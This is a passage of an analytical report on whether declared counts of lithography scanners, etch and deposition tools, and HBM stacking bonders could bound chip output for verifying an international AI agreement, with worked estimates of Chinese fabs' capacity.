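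Immersion scanners differ a good deal in overlay, the error in aligning one exposure with another. Van den Brink's roadmap gives an overlay of 7 nm on real products for the 2009 model and less than 3.5 nm for the NXT:1980Di of 2015. The older machine's error would use up most of a 10 nm gap, and the newer one's about a third. If a declaration listed only "immersion scanners", the two would count as equal, although the older one is poorly suited to the finest layers.

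Fabs check overlay with measuring machines, and the number of measurements per wafer rises even faster than the number of passes. Van den Brink puts it at seven for 28 nm and 59 to 65 for 7 nm without EUV. If the fab finds a misplaced pattern before the etch, it can strip the resist and expose the wafer again. This rework uses scanner time without producing another wafer. A fab that had to repeat one pass in 20 would lose about 5% of its output. After the etch, the error is permanent and some or all of the chips are scrap.

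Small losses compound over many passes. If each critical pass spoiled 1% of the chips (a made-up rate for illustration), 94% would survive six passes, 71% would survive 34 and 54% would survive 62. Moving a scanner from 28 nm to 5 nm would then cut its yearly output of working silicon about 18-fold, but its wafer output only tenfold.

### How much China's immersion scanners could make

Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres tried to convert scanner numbers into wafer numbers in *The Lithography Loophole*, an April 2026 report published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. They start with the 374 DUV scanners that ASML shipped worldwide in 2024, of which 129 were immersion machines. Because Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion sales, Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that those buyers probably acquired close to 90 immersion machines. If the 70% is a share of revenue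 rather than of machines, the true number could be somewhat different.

The report gives each scanner a "theoretical ceiling" of 2.4 million passes a year, which is 275 wafers per hour multiplied by all 8,760 hours. This leaves no time for maintenance, faults or waiting for wafers. But 275 is the low end of the report's range for these machines, and the top speed of 330 would yield 2.9 million passes, so 2.4 million isn't quite a ceiling. The report then estimates that the 90 scanners "could sustain several million 7 nm–class wafer starts", presumably per year.

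Allowing for stoppages lowers the total by only 28% if availability is 90% and utilisation is 80%. A scanner rated at 275 wafers an hour would still make 1.7 million passes a year. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* gives a figure of more than 6,000 wafers for the best days of its latest immersion machines, which would come to 2.2 million over a year if sustained.

Fedasiuk and Torres don't state how many passes they assume per wafer. They write that about a dozen critical layers need two to four exposures each, which would mean 24 to 48 passes, a range that includes van den Brink's 34. At 2.4 million passes a year each, 90 scanners make about 217 million passes, enough for 6.4 million wafers at 34 passes per wafer or 2.5 million at 87. At the record rate of 1.5 million passes a year, they could expose 1.6 to 4 million wafers. "Several million" is therefore a fair estimate of what the scanners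 alone could support.

Actual production appears to be far lower. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Chinese fabs start fewer than 20,000 wafers a month on 7 nm- and 5 nm-class processes. That is fewer than 240,000 a year, between a tenth and a twenty-seventh of the number implied by the American Enterprise Institute's pass figure. At 1.5 million passes per scanner, five to 14 scanners could process all of these wafers.

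Other estimates differ from Nikkei's. The same article cites a SemiAnalysis model in which SMIC was on track for roughly 50,000 wafer starts a month on advanced processes in 2025. It also cites an estimate by the bank UBS of 30,000 to 50,000 for everything at 28 nm and below, though the UBS note is unclear on whether this is total capacity or capacity added in a year. Even 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm would need only 14 to 35 scanners, so the gap remains whichever estimate is right.

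Stockpiling is one likely cause of the gap. According to the American Enterprise Institute report, Chinese firms had about two years to buy immersion scanners before the Netherlands widened its controls in September 2024, so they had good reason to order more than they could use right away. Low yield cannot explain the gap directly, because both figures count wafers entering production rather than working chips.

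Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, told analysts that the company had bought some key equipment early but might not yet have the supporting equipment, so the tools "may not be able to form production lines this year". He did not specify which tools. If they include scanners, a declaration would list machines that currently produce nothing but could start as soon as the supporting equipment arrived.

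Many of the scanners print older chips. SMIC expected to add capacity for about 40,000 wafers a month within the year, and Tom's Hardware thinks this will go mainly to older processes. At 28 nm, the added capacity would occupy 2 to 19 scanners, depending on how many layers need immersion. Older logic chips can therefore account for some of the 90 scanners, but probably not most of them unless the pass counts are near the top of the range.

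Memory makers use immersion scanners too. In one version of the phone they took apart, Ahmad and Wagner found DRAM from CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer. They compare this DRAM to a generation that other companies made several years ago. CXMT cannot buy EUV scanners, so it depends on immersion machines for its finest layers. None of these sources divides the 90 scanners between logic and memory.

SMIC's immature process probably also limits production. A fab with a new process spends scanner time on test wafers and has less reason to expand while many of its chips fail. Both effects would reduce wafer starts, even though yield is not itself part of the count.

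Because of this gap, an upper limit based on China's immersion scanners would be nearly useless for an AI agreement. If the 90 machines produced 6.4 million wafers a year, all carrying dies the size of the H100's, and only 20% of the dies worked, that would still be 83 million working dies. Fedasiuk and Torres report that Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million. The calculation also leaves out the rest of the fleet. They give its size only as "several hundred" and call the machines DUV scanners in one place and immersion scanners in another.

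Their narrower claim, that China has enough scanners to meet Huawei's target, is well supported. At 13 working dies per wafer, 1.6 million dies take about 123,000 wafers, which three to seven scanners could print at 1.5 million passes each. Nikkei's sources describe a plan to reach 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one or two years. At 7 nm, that would take 27 to 70 scanners, fewer than Chinese firms bought in 2024 alone. A further 500,000 wafers a month, planned for 2030, would take 136 to 348. China may already own that many, but keeping them running depends partly on ASML's servicing.

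### SMIC's 5 nm-class process

Immersion scanners have long been used to make 7 nm chips. Jones (2022) points out in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* that TSMC's first 7 nm process used no EUV. He judged the density of SMIC's first version, 89 million transistors per square millimetre, to be close to that of TSMC's. He expected SMIC to reach a second-generation 7 nm or a 6 nm process fairly soon. He thought 5 nm was possible in theory, but only with many cut masks, tight restrictions on chip design and high costs.

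The evidence since then largely fits his forecast. In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process behind Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor as N+3, the successor to SMIC's 7 nm processes. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found N+3 much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Six months later, Ahmad and Wagner measured its density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7 nm process. That density puts N+3 at 6 nm, although news reports often call it a 5 nm process. Its pass count, which is needed to estimate wafer output from scanner numbers, probably lies between those in the 7 nm and 5 nm rows of the table.

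Ahmad and Wagner expect that a successor to SMIC's N+3 process could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, at an estimated 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre. SMIC would have to shrink the pitch of the third wiring layer from the bottom to about 35 nm, which would require quadruple instead of double patterning. The second layer might need the same change. They think each change is plausible on its own, but that combining them would be harder and slower than the step to N+3.

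SMIC has not published its yields. The American Enterprise Institute report puts the yield of SMIC's 5 nm process "as low as 20 percent" and its cost 40% to 50% above TSMC's. Both numbers come from a March 2025 TechPowerUp news item, published months before anyone outside SMIC could examine an N+3 chip, so they are second-hand estimates of a process still in development. In Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*, Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights expects "significant yield challenges" because of the very fine wiring. He infers this from the chip's structure, without a count of failed chips.

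Even a reliable yield for the phone processor would be a poor guide to accelerator yields, because an H100 die is nearly six times as large as the Kirin 9030, which covers about 140 square millimetres. In the simplest model, defects fall at random and a single one ruins a die. Under that model, if 60% of the phone chips worked, only about 5% of H100-sized dies would. Designers can improve on this by switching off faulty sections or using smaller dies, but a yield figure is still of little use for the conversion without the die size.

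The pass count is easier to obtain. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, which is sold to subscribers, reconstructs the complete set of lithography masks for N+3 from the finished chip. Inspectors could therefore estimate how many passes a wafer needs without asking SMIC for its process recipe. However, a teardown shows a chip's structures, materials and dimensions but cannot identify the tools that made it, according to Abt's *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, also written for TechInsights.

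SMIC may not remain the only Chinese company with such a process. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC, on the government's instructions, is licensing N+3 and the version before it to the Hua Hong group, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. Nikkei reports that Hua Hong is expanding its 28 nm and 22 nm production. If Hua Hong adopts the licensed processes, some of the scanners it now uses for those older chips could print 7 nm wafers instead, without changing the number of scanners it declares.

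## Deposition and etch tools

If Hua Hong switched some of its scanners from 28 nm to 7 nm wafers, it would probably need more deposition and etch tools for the extra patterning steps. Declaring these tools might therefore reveal the switch, which a count of scanners would miss. But deposition and etch tools are much harder to count than scanners, because one machine can hold a single process chamber or half a dozen, and two identical chambers can run different processes.

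### What the tools do

Making a chip can take up to 1,500 process steps, according to Garcia Bardon (2020), in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Footprint*. Fabs deposit films in three main ways:

- In chemical vapour deposition (CVD), gases react on the hot wafer and leave a solid film.
- Atomic layer deposition (ALD) splits the reaction in two. One gas coats the surface in a single layer, the tool pumps out the excess, and a second gas reacts with what is left. Each cycle adds an atom's thickness at most, so ALD is slow, but it coats the walls of a deep hole evenly.
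- In physical vapour deposition (PVD), ions knock atoms off a block of metal and the atoms settle on the wafer. Few of them get to the bottom of a deep, narrow hole.

A plasma etch tool turns a gas into a plasma and drives its ions straight down at the wafer to cut steep-sided holes and trenches. AMEC (中微公司), a Shanghai toolmaker, describes two kinds of etcher in its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026). Capacitively coupled (CCP) etchers cut deep holes in hard insulating materials, while inductively coupled (ICP) etchers use lower-energy ions on soft or thin films.

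A few processes are typical of advanced logic, but an inspector might not be able to tell from a tool's model number whether it is making logic or memory chips. Since the 28 nm generation, logic chips have had metal gates, which switch the current in transistors, and AMEC makes a series of ALD tools for the films in them. In DRAM, each memory cell stores its charge in a capacitor, which fabs build in a deep, narrow hole to save area. AMEC lists the same kind of titanium nitride tool for the gates of logic chips and for capacitor plates in memory.

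### One frame, several chambers

Most of these machines are cluster tools, which have a central frame under vacuum, a robot that moves wafers, several process chambers bolted around the outside, and one or more load locks, the airlocks through which wafers enter. The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest describes a range from a single chamber with one load lock to an eight-sided frame with two load locks and up to six chambers. The owner can leave positions empty and fill them later, or swap a chamber for one that runs a different process.

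Even using a cluster tool affects the tool count. *On Scheduling a Photolithography Process Containing Cluster Tools* (Chalil Madathil, Nambiar and colleagues, 2017) shows that a wafer can be coated with resist, exposed, developed and baked in four separate machines or in one cluster. A declaration would list the separate machines as four tools and the cluster as one.

Romauch and Hartl (2016), in *Capacity Planning for Cluster Tools in the Semiconductor Industry*, distinguish two ways of running the chambers. In parallel mode, each wafer visits only one chamber, so three chambers can process three wafers independently. In serial mode, each wafer goes through all the chambers in turn, and the slowest chamber limits throughput. Fabs often have good reason to choose serial mode, since it keeps the wafer under vacuum between steps so that its fresh surface does not oxidise.

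Their worked example has a frame with three identical chambers processing two products. If the time units are minutes, a wafer of the slow product needs six minutes in a chamber and a wafer of the fast one needs five. Ninety wafers of each need 990 minutes of chamber time, which three chambers can finish in 330 minutes. That is about 33 wafers an hour, ignoring the time the robot takes.

Some chambers may be closed to some products. A fab qualifies a chamber for a process step by running test wafers until the results are good enough. Romauch and Hartl show that closing one chamber to the slow product doesn't reduce output, since that chamber can process the fast product all the time. If two chambers were closed to the slow product, the third would need 540 minutes for the slow wafers, and output would fall to 20 wafers an hour. The table also includes a frame with one chamber and a serial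 frame whose slowest step takes six minutes.

| Set-up | Frames | Chambers | Qualified pairs of chamber and process | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chamber, open to both products | 1 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Three parallel chambers, all open to both | 1 | 3 | 6 | 33 |
| Three parallel chambers, one closed to the slow product | 1 | 3 | 5 | 33 |
| Three parallel chambers, two closed to the slow product | 1 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
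| Three chambers in series | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

Counting frames would give one tool in every row, although output varies more than threefold. Counting chambers would distinguish the first row from the other four, but those four still range from 10 to 33 wafers an hour. The serial frame has the lowest output partly because each of its wafers gets three process steps instead of one.

Inspectors learn more from a list of qualified steps, but they would also need the process times and the mix of products. In the fourth row, a fab that stopped making the slow product could process 36 wafers an hour instead of 20 without changing the machine. To calculate an upper limit, inspectors would have to assume that every chamber runs the fastest process it could be qualified for.

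### Load locks, robots and double chambers

Adding chambers to a tool does not always increase its output. Romauch and Hartl assume a tool has two load locks, each holding one lot at a time, so it can work on only two lots at once. If every lot were qualified for just one chamber, a three-chamber tool would always have an idle chamber, and a fourth or fifth chamber would not increase output.

The robot can also be the limit. Herrmann, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluating the Impact of Process Changes on Cluster Tool Performance*, modelled a tool with two chambers for depositing tungsten and one for preparing the wafers. For a lot of 20 wafers and a deposition time of *D* seconds, the total time in seconds was:

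> 640 + max(*D*, 10) + max(*D*, 35) + 8 × max(*D*, 40)

With a deposition time of 80 seconds per wafer, the tool processes 50 wafers an hour. Halving that time to 40 seconds raises output to 69 wafers an hour, but halving it again to 20 seconds raises it only to 71, because moving the wafers then takes up nearly all the time. The tool's capacity therefore depends on the film as well as the hardware, since deposition can limit output when the film is thick, while the robot that moves the wafers limits it when the film is thin.

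Herrmann and colleagues note that a parallel tool can keep running when one chamber fails. If each of three chambers were available 90% of the time and failed independently, a parallel tool would average 90% of its full capacity. A serial tool needs all three chambers, so it would be available only 73% of the time.

The word "chamber" needs a definition too. Some of AMEC's etchers process one wafer in each reactor and others process two side by side, so the company reports the number of stations, or wafer positions. It had installed more than 5,000 CCP stations by the end of 2025. That would be about 2,500 machines if each had two stations, or about 830 if each had six. The station is the safest unit for a declaration because the count doesn't depend on the size of a machine's frame or on whether its chambers hold one wafer or two.

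Such a list would be long. The standard simulated fab in *Learning to Optimize Capacity Planning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) has 1,314 machines of all kinds, and each of its products takes 242 to 583 steps. Tools within a group differ more in real fabs than in this model. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (2025) describes industry data in which some tools cannot run every operation assigned to their group, and the same operation can take longer on one tool than on another.

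Fabs handle this complexity by starting from the process and calculating what equipment it requires. SemiWiki describes commercial software in which engineers enter each step, choosing from 93 types of equipment, and the program works out how many machines they need. An inspector with only a list of machines would have to work out the process from the machines, and many different processes could fit the same list.

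### What the ratio of etch chambers to scanners can reveal

Multipatterning moves part of the work of making fine lines from scanners to deposition and etch tools, which helps the sales of companies that make those tools. AMEC attributes part of the growth in demand for its products to multipatterning, and Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning* describes a significant rise in deposition and etch steps.

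A fab with an unusually large number of etch chambers for its scanners might therefore be making fine lines without EUV. The number of chambers needed to keep up with one scanner is:

> etch chambers per scanner = passes per hour × etches per pass ÷ wafers per hour per chamber

The next table uses the step counts given earlier for each patterning method and assumes that an etch chamber processes 20 wafers an hour, a figure invented for convenience. The immersion scanners run at the record rate of 1.5 million passes a year. The EUV scanners run at either the rate Patel estimated or the highest rate considered earlier.

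| Patterning method | Passes per hour | Etches per pass | Etch chambers per scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, single exposure, Patel's rate | 67 | 1 | 3 |
| EUV, single exposure, highest rate | 207 | 1 | 10 |
| Immersion, single exposure | 171 | 1 | 9 |
| Immersion, litho-etch with four masks | 171 | 1.25 | 11 |
| Immersion, double patterning with one cut | 171 | 2.5 | 21 |
| Immersion, SAQP with two cuts | 171 | 3 | 26 |

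The ratio is high for the two methods that use spacers. Splitting a pattern between several masks barely changes it, because each added etch comes with an added exposure. A fab could therefore do a lot of multipatterning this way without having an unusual ratio.

These ratios also apply to single layers, and most layers on a wafer are coarse. Suppose four layers of TSMC's 87-mask 7 nm process used SAQP with two cuts each, which takes 12 passes and 36 etches, and each of the other 75 passes led to one etch. The whole wafer would need 111 etches for 87 passes, or 1.28 per pass. The fab would have about 11 etch chambers per scanner instead of nine, and slightly slower etching would have the same effect. (The real baseline is lower, since some exposures mark out areas for ion implantation and need no etch.)

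Deposition chambers might be more specific evidence of spacer patterning than etchers are. The Belgian research institute imec developed an SAQP process in which ALD tools deposit silicon dioxide for both sets of spacers, according to Semiconductor Digest. A large number of ALD chambers qualified for that film would therefore suggest spacer patterning. But inspectors would have to learn which process each chamber runs, which a fab may consider confidential.

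### Other reasons for a high ratio

A factory making 3D NAND, the flash memory used for storage, could easily have more etch chambers per scanner than a factory using SAQP. Manufacturers increase the capacity of 3D NAND chips by stacking more layers of memory cells instead of printing finer lines. Counterpoint Research's *Scaling to 1000 Layer 3D NAND in the AI Era* (2024), which draws on material from the toolmaker Lam Research, says the difficulties of stacking are mostly in deposition and etch. AMEC reports that chips with more than 200 layers are in mass production and need holes 40 to 60 or more times as deep as they are wide. Such holes take a long time to cut. A 30-minute etch would occupy a chamber for as long as ten of the three-minute etches assumed above, without using any more scanner time.

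A 3D NAND factory makes neither AI processors nor the DRAM in HBM, so mistaking it for an advanced logic fab would be a serious error. The types of etcher would help to tell them apart, since 3D NAND needs many machines built to etch extremely deep holes. But DRAM capacitors also need deep holes, so etcher types alone would not rule out that a factory makes memory for AI chips.

The most advanced EUV fabs may also have high ratios. In an abstract published by the industry association SEMI, Vahid Vahedi, a senior executive at Lam, expects the move to three-dimensional logic and memory to require more deposition and etching. imec expects pitches below 30 nm to need repeated EUV exposures and etches. Applied Materials' *Materials-Enabled Patterning Helps Eliminate Trade-Offs in PPAC* claims that etching sideways to reshape a pattern can cut the number of EUV masks by half or more. If a fab used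 this method to replace one of two EUV exposures but kept both etches, its etches per pass would double. This is a sales claim about selected layers, but it shows how a high ratio could come from better use of EUV rather than a lack of it.

The ratio is weak evidence of the process a fab is running, because it has so many possible explanations and there are no measured ratios from real fabs to calibrate it. It is more useful for checking whether a declaration makes sense. At the record rate, the 90 immersion scanners that Chinese firms bought in 2024 would make about 15,400 passes an hour. With one etch per pass, they would need about 770 etch chambers. If a state declared 90 scanners and only 200 chambers, either it had left some chambers out or most of the scanners were idle or running slowly. SMIC's remark about key equipment arriving before its supporting tools suggests that idle scanners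 are a realistic possibility. Inspectors could also track the ratio at one site over time and ask what had changed if it rose suddenly.

### Who makes these tools

Several companies make deposition and etch tools, whereas only ASML makes EUV scanners. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research and Japan's Tokyo Electron together sold about 90% of the world's etch tools in the early 2020s. Applied Materials led in PVD, and Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASM International were strong in ALD. In China, AMEC and Naura make etchers, and Piotech specialises in CVD.

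AMEC has grown quickly since then. The Chinese broker Guosen Securities (国信证券, 2023) counted 2,320 of AMEC's CCP stations in production in 2022, less than half the total three years later. AMEC shipped more than 1,000 in 2025 and had installed 1,800 ICP stations by the end of that year. It spent 3.74 billion yuan on research, or 30% of its revenue, which implies sales of about 12.4 billion yuan, compared with the 4.7 billion that Guosen expected for 2022.

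These figures do not measure China's etch capacity for AI chips, because they are cumulative, they include foreign customers, and a growing share of AMEC's new etchers goes to memory makers. Even so, a year's shipments of one type of etcher exceed the 770 chambers in the example above, so a current shortage of etchers at a Chinese fab may not last long.

AMEC says that leading international chipmakers use its etchers for some critical steps at 3 nm and below. Its deposition business is much younger and has shipped just over 300 stations of its main type, low-pressure CVD. Memory and logic makers have placed repeat orders for its tungsten tools, but its PVD tool for copper wiring was still being tested on customers' samples. The company concedes that Chinese equipment still trails foreign equipment in range, performance and capacity for mass production.

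China could therefore become self-sufficient in etch tools before deposition tools. Inspectors would then learn little about its etch capacity from foreign sales records, but could still use those records to find undeclared deposition tools.

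## Tools for stacking memory and packaging chips

Scanners, deposition tools and etchers make phone chips as well as AI chips. The machines that stack DRAM into HBM have a narrower use, because most HBM goes into AI accelerators. Counting these stacking machines could help show how much of a memory maker's output is meant for AI, which a scanner count cannot do.

### Building an HBM stack

The DRAM dies in an HBM stack sit on a base die, a logic chip that passes data between the memory and the processor. Vertical copper connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs) run through the dies. HBM4, the newest generation in production, can have 4 to 16 DRAM dies per stack, according to Eitan's *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, a white paper from the toolmaker ASMPT.

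The memory maker forms the TSVs before it cuts the wafer into dies. A plasma etcher makes narrow, deep holes in the silicon. A CVD or ALD tool lines them with silicon dioxide to insulate the copper from the silicon, and a PVD tool adds a barrier film and a thin seed layer of copper. A plating machine then uses an electric current to fill the holes with copper. *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* (An and Zhao, 2026) describes an Applied Materials plating machine for TSVs less than 3 micrometres (µm) wide and more than ten times as deep as they are wide. A polishing machine removes the excess copper, and further plating adds microbumps, tiny copper posts capped with solder.

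*Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) describes the remaining steps for an experimental stack. The researchers used a temporary bonder to attach each wafer to a stiff carrier, thinned the wafer to 50 µm and plated copper pads on the thinned side. They removed the memory wafer from its carrier, covered its bumps with a film that would fill the gaps between dies, and diced it. They then stacked the memory dies on the logic wafer with a thermocompression bonder and used a 3D X-ray microscope to check for voids, failed joints and misaligned bumps.

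Production dies are thinner still, at about 1/25 of the thickness of conventional DRAM according to An and Zhao. This makes them prone to warping, so some makers deposit an extra film to counteract the stress. Manufacturers test the dies electrically before stacking to keep faulty ones out, then test the finished stacks.

### Thermocompression bonding

A thermocompression bonder picks up a die, lines up its bumps with the pads below, presses it down and heats it until the solder melts, then cools the joint until the solder hardens. The Dutch company Besi makes the Datacon 8800 TC advanced, which places up to 1,000 dies an hour to within about 2 µm. It has two bonding heads, so at that rate each head has 7.2 seconds per die. The heads heat up by 200 °C a second and cool by 100 °C a second, so heating and cooling by 200 °C would take three of those seconds.

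Flip-chip bonders, which make ordinary packages, are faster because a separate oven melts the solder. Besi's *Datacon 8800 CHAMEO advanced* places up to 7,000 dies an hour, but only to within 5 µm. HBM4's pads are 10 µm apart, according to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026), so a 5 µm error could leave a bump halfway to the next pad.

HBM makers use two versions of the process. Samsung puts a film on each die, and the film fills the gap as the bonder makes the joint, so the bonder finishes one die at a time. SK hynix melts all the joints in a stack at once, then injects a moulding compound to fill the gaps. SK hynix still buys thermocompression bonders, presumably to place the dies and hold them until the solder melts. Eitan lists lower throughput as a disadvantage of the film method, so the same bonder may produce fewer stacks at Samsung than at SK hynix.

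### Hybrid bonding

Hybrid bonding joins copper pads directly, without solder. The pads on each surface are set in silicon oxide, and a polishing machine makes the oxide almost perfectly flat and leaves the copper a few nanometres below it. A plasma tool activates the surfaces, then a bonder aligns them and brings them together, and the oxide sticks. Heating to 200–300 °C makes the copper expand until the pads meet and join. A particle less than a micrometre across can hold the surfaces apart and keep many of the pads from connecting.

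In die-to-wafer hybrid bonding, a bonder places tested dies one by one on a wafer. Besi's *Datacon 8800 CHAMEO ultra plus AC* has an accuracy of 100 nanometres and a top speed of 2,000 dies an hour. That speed is for a "dry cycle", in which the machine moves as usual but doesn't bond anything. A hybrid bonder can still be faster than a thermocompression bonder because the heating happens later, in a separate step.

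Wafer-to-wafer bonding joins two whole wafers, which the factory then dices. The Austrian toolmaker EV Group (2026) calls its GEMINI FB machine the de facto industry standard for wafer-to-wafer bonding. In research, imec (2026) and EV Group have joined wafers with connections 200 nanometres apart.

| Method | Maximum speed | Accuracy | Main uses in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-chip | 7,000 dies an hour | 5 µm | Ordinary packages, some AI packages |
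| Thermocompression | 1,000 dies an hour | 2 µm | HBM, AI packages |
| Hybrid, die-to-wafer | 2,000 dies an hour, dry cycle | 0.1 µm | Stacked processors |
| Hybrid, wafer-to-wafer | One pair of wafers at a time | Below 0.04 µm in research | Image sensors, some flash memory |

Sources disagree about which type of hybrid bonding suits HBM. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues, 2026) says that wafer-to-wafer bonding is attractive for HBM because the layers are identical. Tom's Hardware says that HBM needs die-to-wafer bonding, since bonding whole wafers also joins the faulty dies. A simple yield calculation supports Tom's Hardware's view. If 90% of the dies on every wafer worked, only 28% of 12-layer stacks would have no faulty die, even with perfect bonding.

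Testing the dies first removes that loss, but the bonding can still fail. Woychik and colleagues, two of whom work for Besi, multiply the yields of the dies, the bonding and the host wafer to get the yield of the whole system. They consider die-to-wafer hybrid bonding ready for mass production. 아시아경제's *[칩톡]"차세대 HBM 게임 체인저"…K-패키징 강호들 '하이브리드 본딩'에 소매 걷었다* (2026), an article in a South Korean business daily, cites an industry source who put the yield of hybrid bonding for HBM at only about 10%.

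Both could be right, because a processor may have only one or two bonded layers, while an HBM stack has many more. In a 12-layer stack, a 10% yield means each layer succeeds about 83% of the time. Raising that rate to 97% would bring the stack yield to about 70%. Yoon Chang-min, a professor at Inha University, told the same newspaper that chips generally need a yield of at least 60% to break even.

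### Joining memory and processor

In most leading accelerators, the processor and the HBM sit on the same interposer, a thin piece of silicon with its own TSVs. Nvidia and AMD both use TSMC's version, called CoWoS. The packaging plant makes the interposer's TSVs with the same kinds of etching, deposition and plating tools used for HBM. It can print the wiring on older lithography machines because the wires are typically 1 to 2 µm wide, according to Woychik and colleagues.

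A flip-chip or thermocompression bonder then mounts the chips on the interposer. Other machines fill the gaps beneath the chips, encase them in moulding compound, grind the interposer to expose its TSVs and cut the assemblies apart. Another bonder attaches each assembly to a circuit board called the package substrate, and a tester checks the result.

Some AI processors are packaged differently. Intel's EMIB uses small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate instead of a full interposer. Google's TPU uses a version of EMIB with TSVs, according to *한미반도체, HBM TC본더 넘어 2.5D 패키징 공략 본격화* (조, 2026), a news report on the South Korean toolmaker Hanmi. AMD's MI300 has an extra step before CoWoS, hybrid bonding, which stacks its computing dies on other dies.

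Mounting chips on an interposer takes far fewer placements than stacking the memory. An accelerator with two processor dies and eight HBM stacks needs ten placements on the interposer, while building the eight stacks takes 96 placements if each has 12 DRAM dies. A few packaging bonders could therefore handle a large output of accelerators, so overlooking one would matter more than overlooking an HBM bonder.

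The largest die a bonder can handle helps to distinguish tools for stacking memory from tools for packaging processors. Besi's thermocompression model takes dies up to 16 millimetres across, so it can't handle a processor die the size of the H100's, which would be over 28 millimetres on each side if it were square. Hanmi's 2.5D TC Bonder 40 takes chips of up to 40 by 40 millimetres, according to ZDNet Korea's *한미반도체, 세미콘 차이나서 2.5D TC 본더 첫 전시* (2026).

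### What manufacturers use now and what they plan

HBM4 still uses microbumps. SK hynix began mass-producing it in September 2025, and its chips go into Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. Hybrid bonding is already in volume production for logic, in TSMC's stacked chips and Intel's Clearwater Forest server processor.

Solder bumps make a memory stack taller than hybrid bonding does, so many people expected HBM4 to need hybrid bonding too. The standards body JEDEC then raised the height limit from 720 to 775 µm, which Tom's Hardware says left enough room for 16 layers with bumps. ZDNet Korea reports that JEDEC is considering 900 µm, which could delay widespread hybrid bonding by another five years.

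Samsung has sent customers samples of hybrid-bonded HBM4 and plans limited commercial use in HBM4E, the next version, according to The Korea Herald's *Hanwha Semitech unveils 2nd-generation hybrid bonder* (2026). Hanmi launched its first hybrid bonder for HBM in 2020, about a decade ahead of its intended market, and is aiming for mass production in 2029 or 2030.

Launches of thermocompression tools also get delayed. In early 2026, Hanmi expected to launch its Wide TC Bonder for larger memory dies in the second half of the year. By October it had moved the launch to 2027, according to *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* (Chiang, 2026).

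### From bonders to accelerators

The number of stacks that a group of bonders can make is:

> stacks per year = bonders × placements per hour × availability × utilisation × 8,760 ÷ dies per stack × stack yield

"Dies per stack" means only the DRAM dies, because the base dies are already on the wafer. SK hynix ordered 44.2 billion won ($28.7 million) of Hanmi thermocompression bonders in 2026. At the usual price of around 3 billion won each, that is about 15 machines, according to The Korea Herald's *SK hynix orders new equipment worth 44.2 bln won for next-gen HBM4*. The example below assumes that Hanmi's machines have the same specifications as Besi's.

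| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bonders | 15 | The Korea Herald |
| Placements per hour | 1,000 | Besi's maximum |
| Availability | 95% | Besi's specified minimum |
| Utilisation | 80% | Long-run average for fabs |
| DRAM dies per stack | 12 | Assumption |
| Stack yield | 70% | Assumption |
| Stacks per accelerator | 8 | Assumption |

The 15 bonders would make about 100 million placements a year, enough for 8.3 million stacks. About 5.8 million of those would work, which would supply 730,000 accelerators, or 49,000 per bonder. If each accelerator had four stacks instead of eight, the same bonders would supply twice as many accelerators.

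In practice, each thermocompression bonder probably supports fewer than 49,000 accelerators a year. MarketPublishers, a seller of market research and not a strong source, counts 152 of these bonders sold for HBM in 2024. At 49,000 accelerators each, those bonders alone would support 7.4 million accelerators a year. Patel expects Nvidia's Rubin, a single product line, to reach "millions of chips a year" only in 2027. The bonders may run well below their rated speed, or memory makers may own more than they need.

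SemiAnalysis puts the throughput of advanced thermocompression tools at 500 to 1,000 dies an hour. At 500, the estimate falls to 364,000 accelerators, and if stacks also have 16 dies and the yield is 50%, it falls to 195,000. Full utilisation and no yield loss would raise the original estimate to 1.3 million. The highest figure is 6.7 times the lowest, about the same spread as for EUV scanners, though this spread depends on assumed yields and stack heights.

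### How much bonder counts would add

Counting HBM bonders is useful for an AI agreement mainly because the number of bonders limits how many accelerators can be made, even when a memory maker has plenty of scanners. A DRAM plant without stacking machines cannot make HBM, however many memory wafers it produces. The calculated limit is reliable only if inspectors find every bonder, including those at separate packaging plants.

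Bonders are much easier to hide than scanners. Besi's thermocompression bonder measures 1.6 by 1.2 metres and is less than 2 metres tall. Hanmi's bonders cost about $1.9 million each.

A hidden bonder would also add less to AI chip output than a hidden EUV scanner. Patel's gigawatt of Rubin chips needs 170,000 DRAM wafers. If all that DRAM went into HBM and each wafer provided 500 good dies (an assumed number), stacking them would take about 13 bonders at the rate in the example. One bonder could stack the memory for less than 0.1 gigawatts of chips a year, compared with about 0.9 gigawatts for an EUV scanner at its rated speed. A state would have to hide around ten bonders to match one scanner, but ten would cost only about $19 million and take up about 19 square metres, plus working space.

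Several companies make thermocompression bonders. Hanmi has 71.2% of the market, according to 박 (2026), in *한미반도체, HBM5·HBM6용 와이드 TC 본더 첫 선*. Its South Korean rival Hanwha Semitech sold more than 90 billion won of these bonders in 2025, or roughly 30 machines at Hanmi's typical price. ASMPT has over 500 thermocompression systems in mass production worldwide. TrendForce reported in 2024 that Micron was buying from both Hanmi and Japan's Shinkawa, so even one memory maker's bonders may appear in more than one supplier's records.

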